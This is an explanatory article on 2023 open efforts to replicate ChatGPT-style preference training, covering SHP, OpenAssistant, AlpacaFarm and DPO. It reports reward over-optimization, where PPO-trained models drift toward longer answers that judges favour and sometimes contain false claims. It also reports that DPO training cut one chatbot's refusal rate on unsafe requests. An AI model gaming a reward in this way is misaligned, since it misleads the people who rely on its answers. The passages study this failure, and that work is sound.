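# Open Replications of ChatGPT-Style Preference Training in 2023

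## How preference training works, and the Reddit dataset SHP

Preference training adapts a language model using data on which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. Chatbot developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word of text, most of it from the internet. This base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions or answer questions. Further training turns it into an assistant, and since about 2022 that has usually included preference training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 among the models trained this way.

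In 2023, groups outside the large laboratories tried to reproduce this step in public. Six of their projects cover its main parts. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) and OpenAssistant supplied data. AlpacaFarm replaced human judges with simulated ones to make experiments cheaper. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) offered a simpler training algorithm, which was used to train the chatbots Zephyr and Tülu 2. All six projects build on or react to a procedure that OpenAI published in 2022.

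### The InstructGPT procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, then trained the model in three stages.

The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, many of which customers had typed into an OpenAI test page. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers, on about 13,000 prompts, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

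Writing answers is slow, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. OpenAI therefore collected comparisons next. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the company's models had written. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the score.

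Since the contractors supplied orderings and no scores, the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers, *r* is the score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and did so by making the contractors' own answers score zero on average.

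The reward model starts with poor scores and improves by reducing a loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y_w* is the answer people preferred and *y_l* the other one. Suppose the model gives one answer 2.0 and its rival 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scored answer is σ(1.5), or 0.82. If they did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If they did not, the loss is −ln 0.18, about 1.70. Training changes the scores most where the prediction was worst. The pull on the gap between the two scores has a strength of 0.18 when people agreed with the model and 0.82 when they disagreed.

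People also disagree with each other, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons were in the training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

In the last stage the SFT model writes its own answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is the reinforcement learning in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form the objective is

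$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The goal is to find the model π whose answers earn the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. This KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is β times the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the answers that the model in training writes. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, points of reward.

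The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people prefer. It is trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike them. Without the penalty, training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point, people like the answers less as the score rises, which is called over-optimization. The right β has to be set by trial and error, and Ivison and colleagues found that tuning it made a real difference to results.

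OpenAI optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. In each round, the model generates a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO then raises the probability of choices that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to worse ones. It limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, because large changes tend to ruin the model. The usual setup needs four networks at once (the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), and it has to generate new text throughout training, which is slow. DPO later eliminated both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

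The contractors also judged the results. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to that of a fixed opponent. InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had a win rate of 85% against GPT-3 of the same size. The contractors preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of the full GPT-3. These results combine the effects of SFT and preference training, but the contractors also preferred the final models to models whose training stopped after SFT, so the later stages helped too.

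### What outsiders had in early 2023

A university group that wanted to repeat this in early 2023 could get some of what it needed. Meta released the LLaMA base models to researchers in February. On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from a Stanford team, introduced a version of the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. Training on a stronger model's output is called distillation, and it made the SFT stage cheap. But Alpaca's data had only one answer per instruction, so it contained no preferences.

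The main public source of preference data was HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic had released in 2022. HH stands for "helpful and harmless". People talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an early Claude model with 52 billion parameters wrote the replies. Counts of the dataset range from 91,000 to 169,352 pairs, presumably because compilers include different parts of it.

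Outsiders still lacked three things. The first was a large amount of open preference data covering many subjects. Most academic groups could not afford to buy it. Lambert puts the cost of making good use of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. The second was PPO code that anyone had shown to work on a general assistant. OpenAI had published InstructGPT's equations but not its training code or comparison data. The third was an inexpensive way to evaluate models. InstructGPT's win rates came from paid contractors, so each new variant of the method would have needed another round of human judging.

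### Preferences from Reddit votes

Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* addressed the shortage of data without hired annotators. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky took the judgments from the discussion site Reddit, where users had already voted on one another's answers. The dataset holds 385,563 preferences from 18 subreddits, Reddit's forums on single topics.

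Stanford NLP's *SHP* (2023) appeared in February 2023. Its file history shows an upload on 19 February, and an outside user, Dahoas, started a filtered copy, *filtered-SHP* (2023), on 24 February. The dataset is sometimes dated 2022, but that is the date of the paper its creators ask users to cite, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022), which is about measuring how hard a dataset is for a given model.

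Each SHP example consists of a Reddit post that asks a question or gives an instruction, and two comments that reply to it directly. SHP treats the comment with the higher score as preferred, where the score is one plus upvotes minus downvotes. It keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes and more people see them. An earlier comment with a higher score may be the better answer, or it may just have had more readers.

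The creators illustrate this with a post from the cooking forum askculinary by someone who has been using tweezers to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds. Comment A's author suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue, while comment B's author says raspberry stains fade within weeks. In the full record, which DagsHub reproduces, A has a score of 340 and B has 166, and A was posted two seconds after B. SHP therefore marks A as preferred. The label seems sound because two seconds gave neither comment a real advantage, but the rule is crude, since it would have excluded the pair if A had been posted two seconds before B.

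SHP's documentation contains an error that matters to anyone rebuilding the dataset. The numbered selection rules require the preferred comment to be "written no later than" the other, but they should say "no earlier than". The introduction to the same document gives the correct order, as does the definition of the data field seconds_difference, which records how long after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared and is never negative.

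To remove doubtful material, the creators also required a score of at least 10 for each post and at least 2 for each comment. They excluded edited posts, as well as comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked the question. They chose large forums where answers "had to be rooted in some objectivity", such as askscience, and avoided those based on personal experience. Coverage is uneven, with engineering, cooking, baking and the debating forum changemyview supplying more than half of the pairs and asksocialscience supplying 3,041.

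### SteamSHP

To show that a model could learn from these votes, the same team trained two reward models, called SteamSHP, on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Both started from FLAN-T5, an open Google model. The larger has 3 billion parameters and picked the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs. The smaller, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, has 780 million parameters and reached 72.0%. Guessing would give 50%. InstructGPT's reward models scored a similar 72.4%, but the test used different prompts and judges, so the similarity means little.

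Unlike the reward model described above, SteamSHP reads a post and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". To score a single answer, a user leaves the second slot empty and takes the probability of "A". Comparing two such scores instead of the answers themselves lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point, so SteamSHP could in principle serve as a reward model in RLHF.

The team trained SteamSHP-Large on only 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples. They removed examples that were too long for the model and Reddit pairs in which the preferred comment had less than twice the other's score, and they kept at most five pairs from any one post. In a separate experiment on askculinary, a model trained on pairs selected this way was more accurate than one trained on more data when the two comments had similar scores, and no less accurate when the scores were far apart. Two plausible reasons are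 that a narrow lead in votes may be noise and that a model can memorize a comment that appears in many pairs.

Accuracy also varied by forum, from 67% on baking to 82% on social science (where the test set was small). More important for anyone training a general assistant, Stanford NLP warn that a model trained on one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one, and give cooking and cars as an example. Cooks and mechanics apparently favor somewhat different qualities in an answer.

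### Limits of the votes

Reddit users see a comment's current score before they vote, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the votes are not independent opinions. The creators mention this herding effect and caution that their data may not match what people would choose separately. The timing rule does not remove the effect, because a later comment that gets a few lucky votes can pull ahead just as an early one can. Herding may also undermine the filter for clear preferences, since a score twice as high could reflect herding as easily as a strong shared opinion.

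A comment that voters found helpful may also be false. Most comments cite no sources, though askhistorians is strict about sourcing. SHP isn't useful for teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, because its creators left out adult content, picked well-moderated forums and labeled no answer as harmful. They recommend HH-RLHF for that purpose. The votes also reflect the preferences of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

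Another problem is that people wrote all of the answers in SHP, while a reward model in RLHF has to score text from a language model. A chatbot's typical faults, such as a fluent paragraph about something that does not exist, may be rare in a cooking forum. Lambert says that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related model, and SHP is very far from that.

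### Later tests

SHP and its offshoots did poorly in outside tests in 2024. *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. SteamSHP's larger version scored 49.4 overall, where guessing would score 50. It scored 85.5 on ordinary chat, but only 38.4 on reasoning and 29.0 on safety. The low safety score is expected for a model trained only on helpfulness, because the right choice there is often a refusal. SteamSHP was also small and old compared with the other entries, so the data doesn't explain all of its poor results.

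Ivison and colleagues came closer to testing the data itself. They trained one SFT model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets separately. One was SHP-2, a successor to SHP that adds votes from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Another was UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote the answers and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rated them.

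| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Instruction following | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 56.6 | 45.1 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on half a million pairs from SHP-2 did not change the average score. Truthfulness rose, which is a little surprising given the worry about unsourced comments, but coding fell by almost five points. Training on UltraFeedback gave far better results with an eighth of the data. The reason is unclear because UltraFeedback differs from SHP-2 in its prompts, writers and judges. The comparison also did not directly test the original SHP or the use of votes to train a reward model. Still, the results suggest that a large number of votes does not make up for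 their poor quality.

*RLHF Workflow* still included 93,301 SHP pairs in its reward-model mixture, along with data from several other sources. But SHP is not among the four frequently used preference datasets that *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares, or the five in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025).

### Reddit's new terms

SHP's creators collected their data under Reddit's terms for its programming interface (API), with no separate agreement, but later changes to those terms meant that nobody could freely repeat the work. On 18 April 2023, two months after SHP's release, Reddit announced that it would charge large companies for access, with new rules from 19 June (Fortune, 2023). For researchers, the more important change was a new clause, quoted in The Decoder's *Reddit ends its role as a free AI training data goldmine*, that bars the use of posts and comments to train a model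 "without the express permission of rightsholders". Reddit's users own what they write, so under a literal reading, anyone repeating the work would have needed the consent of thousands of commenters.

In its *Responsible Builder Policy*, Reddit extends the ban to non-commercial training without its written approval and tells researchers to apply for access. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that Reddit wanted such training to happen "on clear terms", and praised Google as a partner. The existing SHP files stayed online, but a university group that wanted newer vote data now had to ask Reddit for it.

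## Volunteer judgments in OpenAssistant and simulated judgments in AlpacaFarm

Reddit users wrote the comments in SHP for other Reddit users, whereas OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write and rank messages specifically to train a chatbot. It released the results under a permissive license. The project started in January 2023 with the support of LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open AI datasets, and aimed for an assistant that could run on a single high-end consumer graphics card. AlpacaFarm, from largely the same Stanford group as Alpaca, instead used OpenAI's models to simulate human judges.

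### How a conversation tree grew

OpenAssistant stored its conversations as trees because a prompt can have several replies and each reply can lead to several follow-ups. One tree in the documentation of *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* starts with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" and has two answers. One answer leads to a complaint that math is confusing, including irrational numbers, and then to an explanation of what irrational numbers are.

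*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) explains that volunteers built trees like this through small, separate tasks, so the work of someone who left after a single message still counted. First, someone wrote the opening prompt. Because this task was popular, the site used a lottery to limit how many prompts went on to the next stage. Several people checked each new tree's prompt for spam and unsuitable content. Volunteers then wrote replies as either the assistant or the user, and labeled one another's messages for attributes such as quality, politeness and creativity.

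Finally, volunteers ranked the answers to the same message. Their instructions were to put accuracy and helpfulness first, ignore length, and rank an answer that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above a false one.

Several people ranked each set of answers, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The method counts how many voters prefer each answer to each of the others. It then accepts these pairwise results one by one, from strongest to weakest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose two people rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, and two put A above B, so the merged ranking is A, B, C. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method skips the weakest of the three.

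The tree was now ready for export, and developers could split its rankings into preference pairs, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

The project's founder, Yannic Kilcher (2023), announced the first release on 15 April in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* The release contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 volunteers. Of its 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 consisted of a prompt that nobody had answered, and only 10,968 were complete.

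The volunteers were also a narrow group. Of the 226 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The sample was small and the project recruited it on its own Discord server, so these figures are only a rough guide to the other 13,000 volunteers. A few heavy users contributed a large share of the data, so their tastes have a disproportionate influence on it. Most of the data is in English and Spanish. Spanish is common because well-known people in the Spanish machine learning community publicized the project.

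### OpenAssistant's models

The April version of the paper included a user study in which an OpenAssistant model did almost as well as ChatGPT. People compared the two models' answers to 22 prompts without knowing which was which, and they preferred OpenAssistant's in 48.3% of the comparisons that were not ties. The model was Pythia-12B, an open base model, fine-tuned on OpenAssistant and Alpaca data. It had no preference training, so the study tested the volunteers' writing but not their rankings.

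The near-tie also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAssistant's model won more than 70% of the votes on six of them, and ChatGPT declined to give a direct answer to at least three of those six. Those three asked how to build a bomb, whether Joe Biden or Joe Rogan would win a street fight, and how to rate a painkiller from 1 to 10. OpenAssistant's model answered all three. Without the six prompts, its share of the votes falls to about 34%. It won only 11% on a question about faulty code, where it blamed the indentation and ChatGPT found the actual bug. The project also recruited voters through its own Discord server and social media.

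The final version of the paper, which Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in late 2023, drops this comparison. It adds results for something the April version had only promised, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF:

| Test | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Elo | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Vicuna Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons of chatbots' answers. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 89 points means winning about 63% of the time. OpenAI Evals is a collection of test tasks, and HumanEval measures the share of programming problems that a model solves. RLHF therefore made the answers more appealing to a judge but did not make the model better at tasks with a right answer, and may have made it worse at programming. (HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop amounts to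 about eight of them.)

Köpf and colleagues suspect that the gains were uneven because their reward model was trained mostly on answers written by people, but during RLHF it had to score answers from the model being trained. OpenAI's contractors had ranked samples from the company's own models, whereas only 8,576 of the messages in OpenAssistant's April release came from a language model. SHP had the same weakness because its answers were also written by people.

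This explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested directly by training a second reward model on rankings of the SFT model's own answers and repeating the RLHF. The results could also be explained by the reward model having learned only a style that judges like, which would not improve code. AlpacaFarm used samples from the model itself, and it was still unclear whether anything besides style had improved.

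### Why OpenAssistant closed

Kilcher announced the project's end in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's summary, *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the dataset a success because other groups were already training on it, but could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and handling moderation.

Some users were upset, mainly about how little the team had told them. In JuliaBonita's GitHub discussion *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, someone who appears to be from the team explained that all the founders had other jobs and projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over. Hardly anyone wanted to manage the thousands of people who had been willing to write messages or rank answers.

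The last release, with data up to 5 November, contains 13,854 finished trees. Another 44,550 prompts were still waiting in the lottery.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* so researchers could compare training methods without collecting human judgments every time. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 Alpaca examples and had this SFT model write two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions. Both crowdworkers and simulated annotators then chose the better answer in each pair.

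AlpacaFarm simulates annotators by prompting OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers. It has 13 simulated annotators, of which five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples. One of the GPT-4 prompts includes an instruction to prefer long answers, and another includes an instruction to prefer short ones. AlpacaFarm randomizes the order of the two answers because the simulated annotators tended to favor whichever came first.

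When the labels are for training, AlpacaFarm also flips 25% of them at random, to imitate people who judge inconsistently. If the annotators prefer an answer with probability *p*, the probability after flipping is

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

Flipping labels turns a 90% preference into a 70% preference and leaves an even split unchanged, so it weakens every preference but never reverses one. AlpacaFarm does this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, half of which agree with the annotator by chance. This also halves the cost, since coin tosses are free. A thousand training judgments cost $6, compared with $12 without the coin tosses and about $300 for crowdworkers.

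Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker. Guessing would give 50%, so many of these pairs were hard even for people to judge. The human figure may be slightly high, because Dubois and colleagues had hired only workers who agreed with them on a qualifying test, and they dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

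### Would simulation lead to the same conclusions?

The main test of AlpacaFarm was whether it ranked training methods in the same order as human judges. Dubois and colleagues trained models with several methods on simulated labels and had simulated annotators evaluate them, then did the same with human labels and human judges. All win rates below are against Davinci003 on 805 instructions. The team did not train GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 or the LLaMA base model, so for these models only the judges differ between the columns.

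| Model | Simulated (%) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-n | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| SFT plus preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B (base model) | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Best-of-n samples *n* answers from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, without changing the model. Expert iteration fine-tunes the SFT model on answers chosen this way, so that it can produce similar ones in a single sample.

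The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. Their differences are mostly minor, since only two pairs of neighboring models change places. But models ranging from an untrained base model to GPT-4 are easy to rank. Without the four models that the team did not train, the correlation is 0.94, which is still high but based on only six models. All six started from LLaMA 7B, and the instructions were fairly simple requests without follow-up questions.

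PPO had the highest win rate of the methods when humans judged the outputs. Using 10,000 human-labeled pairs that cost $3,000, it raised the win rate from 44% for the SFT model to 55%. SFT had produced a much larger gain, raising the base model's win rate from 7% to 44%.

Dubois and colleagues also released their PPO code, which gave outsiders an implementation that was shown to work on a general assistant. They started from older OpenAI code and made two important changes. PPO estimates how much better or worse each result was than expected, and existing code rescaled these estimates within small parts of a batch. That made training unstable, so the team rescaled them across the whole batch. Like OpenAI, they also started the value model from a copy of the reward model instead of the SFT model. The best results came after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on a machine with eight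 A100 GPUs.

Simulation was less useful for choosing settings. The team settled on a KL penalty weight β of 0.002 for simulated labels and 0.02 for human ones, so anyone who moves a method from AlpacaFarm to human data has to retune it.

### Longer answers

With human judges, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model had a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55% against 53%. This is an artifact of the team's instruction to ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so that the simulated annotators could read them. ChatGPT's answers averaged 333 characters, while the PPO model's averaged 683 at 40 steps. Crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. In a later test with slightly different simulated annotators and no length limit, ChatGPT had a win rate of 89% and the PPO model 44%.

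Nearly every method that used preferences made answers longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. PPO more than doubled that average, and best-of-16 raised it to 565. Longer answers aren't always worse. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model explained each one, which many people would find more useful.

But the additional text may be wrong. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model replied that the German people had. The PPO model trained on human labels wrote a short history of the city that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor of Germany, as its mayor. Dubois and colleagues write that they do not know whether their training improved accuracy or knowledge. OpenAssistant had told its volunteers to ignore length when ranking, but AlpacaFarm did not give its crowdworkers this instruction.

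### Noisy judges and over-optimization

AlpacaFarm's most important finding is about over-optimization, which happens when people start to like answers less as the reward-model score rises. Dubois and colleagues compared three sources of judgments: the crowdworkers, the 13 simulated annotators with flipped labels, and a single GPT-4 prompt set to give the same answer every time. For each source, they trained a reward model, used PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration to reach increasingly high scores, and had the same kind of judge evaluate the results.

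The win rate rose and then fell with both the crowdworkers and the noisy simulated annotators, but it did not fall with the single GPT-4 judge. A researcher who relied on that judge would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer and that picking the best of 1,024 answers was much better than PPO. The human results contradict both conclusions.

This is probably because inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which overrates more answers. AlpacaFarm measured inconsistency by how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for crowdworkers, 43% for the noisy simulated annotators and 10% for the GPT-4 judge.

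AlpacaFarm chose the amount of label noise to produce the match with human behavior, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. It tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and kept the lowest rate at which over-optimization appeared. Using 13 different annotators without any flips did not produce over-optimization. The experiment shows that noisy labels can cause over-optimization, but not that they are the main cause when the judges are people.

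The noise in AlpacaFarm's simulated labels was useful for studying training methods but harmful for training an actual chatbot. When crowdworkers judged the finished models, PPO with the noisy labels had a win rate of 43%, no better than the SFT model's 44%. PPO with labels from the consistent GPT-4 judge reached 50%, and PPO with human labels reached 55%. Training on GPT-4's labels produced about half as much improvement over SFT as training on human labels. Zephyr and Tülu 2 later relied on GPT-4's judgments too.

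### Later work on simulated annotators

More recent research suggests that random flips are a crude imitation of human disagreement. AlpacaFarm flips labels as often on obvious comparisons as on close ones, whereas people disagree more on some questions than on others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders who had labeled the same texts, and found that the models disagreed with the coders mostly on texts the coders also disagreed about. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that some annotators in its data tended to use certain labels more often than other annotators did, which random flips cannot capture.

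Using more varied models might not solve the problem, since models seem to disagree with one another less than people do. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting answers on 10 to 20% of examples from a safety dataset, and the paper cites earlier findings that human annotators disagree more on such tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also warns that model judgments understate how much people differ. Models also can't reliably predict where people will disagree, according to work by Ni and colleagues described in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026).

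Much of this evidence comes from labeling single texts and may not carry over to choosing between two chatbot answers. If it does, simulated annotators may still be good enough to find the better of two training methods on average, but they would be a poor guide to how a method handles questions on which people genuinely disagree.

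## Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and how it compares with PPO

AlpacaFarm gave outsiders working PPO code, but running it still required a reward model, a value model and newly generated answers throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs none of these. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from a known formula for the best possible model under the RLHF objective and uses it to turn preference training into supervised learning on preference pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes three other methods without reinforcement learning that were published at about the same time, but DPO became the most popular.

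### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for the model π with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. For a single prompt *x*, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer *y*. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the same quantity in another form:

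$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the normalizing term that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on π, so training can only affect the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best model is π* itself. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales them. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.1 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

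Nobody can build π* directly from this formula, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^45 answers of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the difference into the usual reward-model loss, with the model in training π_θ in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

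$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here *s*(*y*), called the implicit reward, acts as the score that a reward model would give. Training fits it to the pairs, and the resulting language model is, in theory, already the best one for that reward.

DPO keeps only two of PPO's four networks, the model in training and the reference model, and uses them only to compute the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. Developers still have to choose β.

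### A worked example

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so even a sensible answer can have a log-probability of around −50. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer −50 and the rejected one −48, and β is 0.1. The table shows the loss at the start and after two possible courses of training.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Predicted probability | Loss |
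|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After training, case 1 | −45 | −53 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| After training, case 2 | −55 | −63 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. These rewards measure only changes from the reference model, so the margin starts at zero even though the reference model makes the rejected answer about seven times as likely as the preferred one. In case 1, the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5. Multiplying these changes by β gives implicit rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. The margin is therefore 1.0, and the predicted probability that people choose the preferred answer is σ(1.0), or 0.73.

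The gradient of the loss pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight on this push is β times the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order, so in case 1 the weight falls from 0.50β to 0.27β during training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

Case 2 has the same loss, even though the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely than it was at the start, because the rejected answer has fallen further. The probability removed from these two answers must go to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not directly limit which ones.

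### Preferred answers that become less likely

This often happens in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, OLMo-1B, a small open model, had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They trained it on a single prompt, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten such runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

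Their explanation is that the model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so training that lowers the probability of one also tends to lower the probability of the other. The direction that separates the two words may have little to do with disagreement, and "Yes" can happen to lie along it.

The effect can also make a chatbot less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot, on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented the drop, and worked better than others' proposal to add a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answer.

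*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on both training and test prompts. It also notes that similar pairs are common in datasets such as UltraFeedback, where several language models answer the same prompt. A falling probability isn't always a problem, since many different wordings can make an equally good answer. But because displacement can occur, developers can't judge a DPO run by its loss alone.

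### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

DPO and RLHF lead to the same model only under certain conditions. One is that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single hidden score. No set of scores can describe people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. RLHF with an ordinary reward model has the same limitation, so the limitation is not a reason to choose one method over the other.

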